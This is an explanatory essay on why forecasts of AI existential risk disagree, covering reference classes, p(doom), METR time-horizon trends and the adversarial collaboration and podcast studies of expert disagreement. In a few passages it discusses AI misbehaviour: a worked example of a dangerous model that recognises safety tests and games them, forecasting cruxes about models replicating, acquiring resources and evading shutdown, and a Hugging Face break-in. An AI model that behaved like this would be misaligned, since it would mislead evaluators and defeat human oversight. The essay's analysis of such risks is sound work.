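Deduction starts from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate to larger ones. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and the behaviour of governments, and nobody has comparable laws for predicting either. Some forecasters estimate when general AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

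The remaining method is subjective estimation, in which forecasters weigh what they know and give a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point out that they differ by a factor of 100 or more. They use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of a rare danger. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Telling from their records which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

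The argument about track records is correct, but it applies to low estimates as well as high ones. No record can show that 1% is too high or that one in a million is about right. Narayanan and Kapoor say they set aside possible underestimates because the people who want to restrict AI rely on high estimates and should have to justify them. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but other fields assign it differently. A drug company, for example, has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

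*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records two critics of doom forecasts who say that nobody can validly assign a probability to something that has never happened and has no known mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in policy, but they largely agree with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, that one-off events can have probabilities.

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander defends giving numerical probabilities for uncertain events. He argues that a probability expresses how likely an outcome is, not how much the forecaster knows, so a person should give 50% for heads on both a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction. He also argues that percentages are clearer than words such as "unlikely", which could describe either a landing on Pluto by 2050 or a trip to another galaxy. He accepts that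 people should treat their probabilities about AI as more tentative than a weather forecast.

Alexander's weakest claim is that someone with no knowledge should put the chance that AI could destroy the world at 50%. That figure depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If the options are "AI destroys the world", "AI badly damages it" and "AI does neither", a person who knows nothing would give each a third. But Alexander's main point holds, since an official who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, just without a number.

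A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises another objection. The two say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asks how they can be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They also want policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one, and the reader suggests that such policies should have to work if the risk is high too. The essay therefore gives good reason not to treat a 3% chance of extinction as a measurement, but much less reason to plan as though the chance were close to zero.

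### One record, two starting rates

Analysts who agree on the historical record can still reach very different forecasts if they choose different reference classes. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another forum post, argues that because humans have never gone extinct, any estimate of the danger from technology should start at zero. Taken literally, this means no evidence could ever raise the estimate, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. It would stay at zero even if AI took over one country after another.

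Laplace's rule of succession is an old statistical method for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For an event that has never happened, this is 1 / (*n* + 2), which shrinks as the number of trials grows.

One analyst estimates the risk of human extinction by counting centuries. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so this analyst puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. Another analyst counts technologies that transformed society, such as farming, printing and electricity. If there have been 24 and humanity survived them all, the chance that the next one destroys it is 1 in 26, or about 4%. Both analysts applied Laplace's rule of succession to a record with no extinctions,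 but their starting estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise them to 0.3% and 29%.

Neither class is obviously wrong. Centuries make a poor class if the danger comes from something new. The class of technologies is also poor if most of the 24 could not conceivably have killed everyone, since surviving the printing press is then little evidence that AI is safe. Alexander makes a similar point when he says that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Both counts are also limited as evidence because any analyst alive to make them would have found zero extinctions.

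In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the difficulty of choosing which class of cases to base a probability on. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) cites him but argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models and different models naturally give different answers. Even if that is right, an official who receives a forecast of 4% still needs to know that the analyst reached it by counting technologies.

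### When the same evidence pushes people apart

In the examples so far, both analysts became more worried. But sometimes the same evidence makes one person more confident in a claim and another less so. Psychologists often took this as proof of irrationality until *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that careful reasoners can diverge in this way too. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces, so she concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones has them and concludes the opposite.

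Jern and his colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs further apart. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and both people agree on how it depends on that, it must move them in the same direction whatever their priors. They can move apart if the evidence also depends on something else, such as who is playing white in a chess game, and they hold different beliefs about it. When the researchers chose the probabilities at random for simple problems with such an extra factor, people moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of cases.

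They also tested whether people behave this way by asking 417 people to diagnose a patient from a chart showing how common four invented diseases were, then showing them two contradictory test results. In one group, the chart gave people good reason to dismiss the result that went against their first diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became more certain of their first diagnosis, against 22% of a comparison group whose results did not favour either side. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 adults and found a similar pattern, 45% against 31%. But the average change in certainty barely differed between the two groups, so people moved apart less than perfect reasoners would have.

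Jern and colleagues reinterpret a 1991 study that is closer to AI safety. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. The supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became surer that it was dangerous. Supporters may have assumed that even a safe plant would break down now and then, but that the breakdown would be contained. Opponents may have assumed that a safe plant would not break down at all. Jern and colleagues claim only that the study cannot rule out this explanation.

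Now suppose that an AI model gets a perfect score on a safety test. Two analysts both thought it 50% likely to be safe beforehand. They agree that a safe model would get a perfect score 60% of the time, because even safe models make mistakes. They also agree that a dangerous model would get one 20% of the time if it could not tell that it was being tested, and always if it could. They differ only on how likely the model is to recognise a test:

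| | Trusting analyst | Suspicious analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model recognises tests | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a perfect score if it is safe | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a perfect score if it is dangerous | 28% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of "safe" | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| Belief that it is safe, after a perfect score | 68% | 39% |

Further perfect scores on similar tests would make the two analysts' forecasts diverge more. To resolve their disagreement, they would need evidence about whether the model can recognise tests, and arguing about whether it is safe would not give them that evidence.

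This explanation cannot justify every response to evidence. The philosopher Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people who follow Bayes' rule cannot predict which way their own opinions will move. If they expected to become more confident, they should already be more confident. The trusting analyst must therefore be ready to drop to 36% if the model makes mistakes, and the suspicious one to rise to 83%. A suspicious analyst who would become more suspicious after either a perfect or an imperfect score is not following the rule. In practice, people can often predict how their views will develop among like-minded colleagues. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that this can also be rational, but only under a theory other than the standard Bayesian one.

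Trust in whoever supplies the evidence can have the same effect as beliefs about the test. Gelpí and colleagues give the example of a study that finds a vaccine safe. That result is consistent with safe vaccines and honest scientists, but also with unsafe vaccines and scientists who manipulate their data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example from AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusual access to the company and examined how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR's judgement more will therefore give its conclusions more weight.

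The report also led readers to update different beliefs. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes becoming much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson notes that readers who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up should instead conclude that progress has become easier, which also supports further acceleration.

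### Extending a trend or waiting to see

Analysts also differ in how readily they extrapolate. Some extend a measured trend into the future, while others want to see an effect before they believe in it. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, sides with the extrapolators. It compares people who dismissed ChatGPT to beachgoers who carry on as normal while the sea draws back before a tsunami.

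The most often disputed trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that a model completes half the time. In 2025, METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted METR's data to an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. On their curve, growth began to slow in June 2025. They warned that the data alone could not rule out either curve and that they were not offering a rigorous forecast.

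An S-curve has reached half its final height at that point, so the paper's curve implied that time horizons would never be much more than twice those of mid-2025. Analysts who extrapolated the exponential trend were right about it. FAI reported that on the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the trend. In November 2026 METR updated its plot and added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the original plot had shown task lengths doubling every four months, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

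Alexander collects similar mistakes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). Forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates and rising solar installations were about to level off, but both trends continued for years. Alexander also gives an example of a real plateau. The airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when engineers reached the limits of one kind of engine and nobody would pay to develop another.

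For trends whose causes nobody understands, he suggests assuming that they will continue for about as long as they have already lasted. In one version of this rule, the chance that a trend ends within the next two years is 2 divided by (2 + its age in years). If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance is 2/9, or 22%. But the answer depends on the starting date, and choosing that date amounts to choosing a reference class. Ge and colleagues treat "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, as a separate technology that began in September 2024. That trend was 20 months old in May 2026, so the same rule gives it about a 55% chance of ending within two years.

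Extrapolation can also fail while the trend continues, if people misread what the trend measures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and appear as equal steps on the graph. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

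Extending a trend from tasks with checkable answers to other kinds of work is a larger leap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An analyst who extends the software trend to all intellectual work assumes that progress will carry over, and these results count against that assumption, at least for now.

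Waiting for direct observation works well when harms are frequent, visible and reversible. A department can test a program that sorts benefit claims in a single office, count the errors and switch it off if there are too many. Waiting works badly when effects arrive faster than institutions can respond. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so a regulator that spends a year gathering evidence about one generation of models will be making rules for a very different one. If a harm can happen only once, observing it would come too late to help prevent it.

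### What one probability of doom leaves out

Public debate often reduces these choices to a single number called p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a disaster for humanity. Wright (2026) reported in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10%. Wright also reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10% to 25%.

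In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) asks what P(doom) estimates are meant to achieve. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to inform a decision. Tetlock improved forecasting by making experts define the outcome, set a deadline and wait for the result, but this doesn't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to check the forecast. Harford sees more promise in a project Tetlock has joined, in which AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, because the smaller ones can be observed and may help in assessing forecasts of the larger ones. Those systems estimate the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

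People often give a p(doom) without specifying a clear outcome or a date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be similarly bad.

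Survey forecasts also depend on who is asked and how their answers are summarised. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a newspaper could accurately report either figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, which people answered before an event at Harvard. They had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

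A forecast may or may not assume that people will try to prevent the disaster. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids to illustrate the difference. If astronomers were sure that they could deflect any asteroid, the chance of extinction from an impact would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect them. Analysts can calculate how dangerous asteroids would be if nobody acted. They can't do the same for AI, because people have to build it, and companies make their products controllable partly so that customers will buy them.

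Analysts can use a number in a calculation without stating the assumptions behind it. The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is right for a world of eight billion people, but if the 0.1% is a guess that could be a hundred times too high, the expected number of lives saved could be 80,000.

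Harford describes planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast of demand would have been little help in deciding what to build.

Two analysts who both report a p(doom) of 10% can differ in a similar way. One may think there is a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2050 and a 50% chance that it then destroys humanity. The other may be certain that someone will build it and think there is a 10% chance that it destroys humanity. The first has more reason to favour keeping superintelligence from being built, and the second to favour making it safe. If they learned tomorrow that a company had built it, the first would raise the estimate to 50% and the second would stay at 10%. *The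 Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the figure into four component probabilities and says that no known study had asked experts for them.

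## What do experts who disagree about AI risk disagree about?

Two research teams have looked for the beliefs that underlie opposing views of AI risk. One had people who disagreed work together for eight weeks, and the other used language models to analyze what guests had said in podcast interviews.

### Eight weeks of argument

The eight-week project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people with opposing views agree on the questions and methods in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran it in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists selected for a record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical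 questions.

How the organisers recruited participants affects how to interpret the results. Every sceptic had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament, and had argued well for that estimate. For the concerned group, the organisers looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who they expected would put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

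The organisers had therefore built in a wide gap before anyone made a forecast. In the earlier tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction a 3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.38%, an eightfold difference. In the collaboration, the initial medians for existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%, a 250-fold difference. An official who hears that experts differ by a factor of hundreds is hearing about people chosen from the two ends of the range.

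Participants argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading that made the case for concern, as well as question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptical case persuades the concerned.

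Neither side persuaded the other. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they moved slightly towards the concerned group by the median but away from it by the mean.

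### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest, which critics had suggested after the earlier tournament, is that the two sides had never properly heard each other. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Sceptics said that killing everyone is hard, that humans will probably learn to control AI and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group attributed much the same points to them. The sceptics could likewise explain the concerned group's arguments that progress had been fast, that nobody knew how to give AI the right goals and that competition would make companies careless. The researchers call this moderate evidence against the explanation. "Moderate" seems fair, because three concerned participants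 were dissatisfied with the sceptics and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics, when summarising their opponents' case, left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own list began with the reverse claim, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

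Some invented figures show how much the assumed default outcome can matter. If extinction requires ten separate failures, each with a 50% chance of happening, its probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If survival requires three separate successes, each 90% likely, its probability is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% risk of extinction. These results are close to the two groups' opening medians. Neither calculation needs an especially pessimistic or optimistic figure for any single step. They differ in which outcome is assumed to happen by default, and a person can repeat all of an opponent's arguments without noticing that the opponent starts from the other default.

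### What would change their minds by 2030

The researchers also asked whether the groups expected different things in the next few years, in which case the groups could wait and see who was right. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Participants made forecasts on 33 of them in about ten minutes each and on four in more depth. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely they would then think an existential catastrophe was.

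Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by its "value of information", which is how much a forecaster can expect to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice thinks catastrophe is 20% likely. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will go up to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 15.7%. A standard formula from information theory gives the size of a move from an old probability *p* to a new one *q*:

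*q* × log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's move up measures 0.0080 and her move down 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so resolving the crux is worth about 2% as much. The researchers used logarithms so that a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would not look trivial beside a move from 15% to 18%.

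Two per cent was a good score in this study. The median score for each person's best question was 5% of an oracle's in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

A crux can be informative to both people without bringing their views closer, so the researchers separately scored how much each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the ideal case, Alice thinks catastrophe is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely, but both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so they will agree once they find out in 2030.

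The groups found nothing like this. One of their best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For the median pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

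The group medians show why it closes so little of the gap. The median sceptic thought such a finding only 1% likely and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% in response, a tenfold increase but less than one percentage point. The concerned group thought the finding 25% likely, and its median forecast would be 25% with it and about 23% without it. On these figures, the two sides would end up 23 or 24 percentage points apart whatever METR finds.

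Whichever questions are chosen, someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever holding a forecast above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Very confident people must therefore expect to stay confident, but they can still be wrong, or change their forecasts a lot if something happens that they thought almost impossible.

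Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. When asked what they would think if an AI resisted being switched off, a concerned participant might picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a minor laboratory result that only technically met the wording. Each would then update their views to fit the event they had pictured, so the crux would do little to reduce their disagreement.

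The questions that mattered most to one group mostly mattered little to the other. Concerned participants' estimate of the risk would fall sharply, to 2%, if experts of their choosing agreed that a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (the problem of giving AI the right goals) should work. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone was likely to develop technology capable of killing everyone, or whether a developer had shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power. Of the questions to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and five named alignment researchers for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in good judges than a wish to conform, but they say that either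 of these, or motivated reasoning, could explain why the groups converged so little.

For the median person in either group, six questions had no value for forecasting extinction, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the United States would require testing of AI before release. A question about cyberattacks had hardly any more value. Under the wording in *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code for the study, at least half of the ten most expensive attacks before 2030 would have to rely on AI, and a breach would have to kill or injure at least a hundred people. A participant called Eve gave this a 15% chance and put her p(doom) at 3% whether or not it happened. A minister can therefore work out how to protect hospitals from cyberattacks before Eve and her opponents agree about extinction.

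### The cruxes in December 2026

Most of the questions have three or four years left to run. Those with clear enough wording to check now stand as follows:

| Event by 2030 | Chance given by concerned group | Chance given by sceptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | Has happened, on any ordinary reading |
| METR or a similar body finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | The Hugging Face break-in does not settle it |
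| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 2% | Has not happened |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | Spending is rising steeply |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | The White House framework of August 2026 is voluntary |

Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve the problems in the mathematics question before 2030, and the concerned group thought it less likely than the sceptics did. Yet their own answers imply that a result such as DeepMind's in number theory should hardly change their risk forecasts. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if AI solved such problems and about 24% if it did not, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it did not. But the question covered any time before 2030, and participants may learn more about the speed of progress from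 a solution in 2026 than the question allowed for.

Investment in AI has risen, when a fall would have reassured both groups. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, Goldman Sachs projected in August that capital spending on AI would pass $1 trillion worldwide in 2026.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Sceptics had told the researchers that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them, though theory did not, and the break-in was arguably such a demonstration. It still doesn't meet the condition in the METR question, which requires a finding that models can do all three things. Concerned participants might think it comes close, while sceptics might see it as an accident in a test. Asking the same 22 people the question again would show whether the sceptics change their views as much as they said they would.

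### The next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the long run. The researchers found both the closest agreement and the widest gap between the groups in these expectations. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. Their disagreement therefore did not come from Stadelmann's main reason for dismissing existential risk, which is that no plausible path leads to general AI.

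The two groups also gave similar estimates of how likely AI was to do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

Much of this near-agreement comes from the wording of the question, which covers more kinds of harm and about thirteen times as many years. A harm with a 30% chance of happening over a thousand years, at a constant rate, has less than a 3% chance of happening before 2100, so a sceptic can be quite pessimistic about the long run and still give a low figure for this century. But timing explains only part of the disagreement, because the sceptics also thought total destruction much harder to bring about than serious harm. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than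 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1%. The concerned group's median was 32%, so the two groups disagree about much more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

The two groups differed most over power. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' answer is puzzling because they also expected AI to out-think people in nearly every field by 2100, 350 years before they expected it to displace humans. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Forecasting Research Institute researchers say they have yet to explain the gap properly. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the same step, from greater capability to power, and it looks like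 a better place to search for cruxes than another benchmark of what AI can do.

Some sceptics who gave low forecasts still considered the risk serious enough to matter for policy. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote one, under the alias Gus. Another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. On that view, an official could choose a policy without settling which of those forecasts is right.

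The last explanation was that the groups held different worldviews, and AI was only one of the things they disagreed about. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Each group was in effect choosing which past cases to compare AI with, and neither set of cases includes a species that built its own successor and decided how to train it.

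The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether concerned people reason this way about everything or only about AI, since the latter might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, because they can't point to the record as people who expect continuity can. That explains why their arguments are longer, but as the first reader answered, it doesn't make them more reliable, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

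The same reader thought it a bad sign that such arguments had failed to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records and little at stake. A participant objected that the organisers had chosen these sceptics because they disagreed. The reader pointed out that superforecasters in the earlier tournament, who had not been selected for scepticism, had barely changed their minds either. The two projects show that the case for concern seldom persuades superforecasters. They are weaker evidence about whether it is correct, because those forecasters earned their records mostly on political questions that resolved within months, and several of the concerned participants also had strong records on short-run questions.

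### Five kinds of premise

The collaboration involved only 22 people and ranked many cruxes on ten-minute forecasts, so it could not show how common these differences are. *Why They Disagree*, which Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong revised in September 2026, covers far more speakers without needing their cooperation. The three researchers extracted what guests said about AI's risks and effects from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that began in 2018. They collected 1,943 conclusions, along with the premises behind each.

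Two language models broke up each argument independently, and a third compared their work with the original and decided on the final version. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. The models labelled every premise as one of five types:

| Type of premise | What it states | Example from a guest | What might settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
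| Factual | What is true now or was true before | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | Collecting data |
| Forecast | What will be true | People will have AI assistants at least as smart as an attacker's AI | Waiting for evidence |
| Causal | What leads to what | Such an assistant will block manipulation as a spam filter does | Research and critical tests |
| Definitional | What a term means or covers | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | Clarifying the terms |
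| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI | Negotiation or reframing |

The first three examples come from Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers catastrophic risks overstated. The fourth is from Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models compared the two men's arguments to find "root" disagreements, which would remain if the pair settled everything else. One is about how AI will develop. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modify themselves. Settling this would resolve four of their other disagreements. They also disagree at root about whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows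 no second attempt.

The researchers did this for every pairing of an optimistic with a pessimistic conclusion on the same subject, unless both came from the same person. Existential risk alone gave 9,182 pairs, of which 82% contradicted each other. They then compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of the premises in the same arguments. If people disagreed equally often about every type, the two shares would match. In the table, the second figure in each cell is the share of premises:

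| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% against 28.6% | 37.8% against 29.0% | 42.3% against 24.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% against 10.7% | 47.8% against 18.9% | 10.7% against 12.1% |
| Factual | 19.0% against 38.6% | 7.5% against 33.8% | 6.9% against 34.2% |

On existential risk, guests spent much of their time on current facts but disagreed more about what will happen and what causes what. This fits the adversarial collaboration, in which the two groups agreed about the present but differed over what would follow from it. The low figure for disagreement about facts needs some care, since guests use many factual premises because nobody disputes them, such as Yampolskiy's premise that perpetual motion machines are impossible. Almost a fifth of the root disagreements about existential risk were still factual.

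Another difficulty is that the method pairs podcast guests who spoke years apart. Someone who doubted rapid progress in 2018 may appear to disagree with a guest from 2026 who had seen eight more years of progress. Some of the disagreements over forecasts may already have ended.

*Why They Disagree* also partly addresses the argument over multi-step reasoning. Pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with averages of 5.85 and 5.47. Within a given topic, the two sides used a similar mix of types of premises. The pessimists showed no particular preference for theory, at least among people who agree to hours-long podcast interviews.

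Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs were over forecasts. Optimists expected AI, like earlier technologies, to move people into better work and create new jobs to replace the old ones. Pessimists replied that this pattern would not repeat because AI can automate thinking, or that the gains would go to a few people.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about the economy and found that most of their disagreement came from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would become so capable. In the podcast study's terms, this disagreement would be mainly causal. That differs slightly from the podcast study's own result, but the two are easier to reconcile than they look, because a forecast such as "AI will destroy more jobs than it creates" depends on a causal belief about how firms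 and workers respond. Whichever label is used, another test of AI's abilities would leave most of these economists' disagreement unresolved.

Their reasons support the same conclusion. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. Others noted that power plants and data centres take years to build and that businesses take years to adopt new tools. These objections could all hold even if AI were very capable. Karger, Rosenberg and Tetlock worked on both this survey and the adversarial collaboration, so the similar findings are not independent confirmation.

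In the debate on human relationships, only a quarter of the opposed pairs contradicted each other, since the optimist and the pessimist were often talking about different things. Eugenia Kuyda, an optimist about conversational AI, said that it can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results but denied that comfort from an artificial partner is the good she was trying to measure. More trials like those Kuyda cites would not resolve this disagreement. Values accounted for 33.4% of disagreements in this debate but 25.6% of premises, though there were too few conclusions to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

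### Do values matter so little?

On existential risk, by contrast, values made up only 11.1% of root disagreements, compared with 16.6% of premises. *Why They Disagree* treats the dispute as one about forecasts and causes rather than morals, though the figures support that reading less strongly than they appear to. If it is right, that is good news for governments, because research can help with questions about causes and forecasts but can't determine what people should want.

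Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, a higher share than for any other type of premise. To address this, Koçak, Puranam and Truong had the models fill in the missing premises by assuming that each speaker meant to argue coherently. This recovers the value an argument needs, but perhaps only in its least controversial form. If a guest warns of extinction, a model will supply the premise that extinction is bad, and it will supply the same premise for a guest who says the danger is small. The two guests will appear to agree, though they may disagree strongly about how much present comfort or freedom to give up for a small reduction in the danger. Neither argument needs a premise about that tradeoff to reach a conclusion about how big the danger is.

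The choice of speakers pushes in the same direction. They are guests on one podcast with a scientific and technical bent, and many are experts or close to it. People who fear losing their livelihoods to AI, or who object on religious grounds to machines that imitate people, would probably bring more varied values to the same questions.

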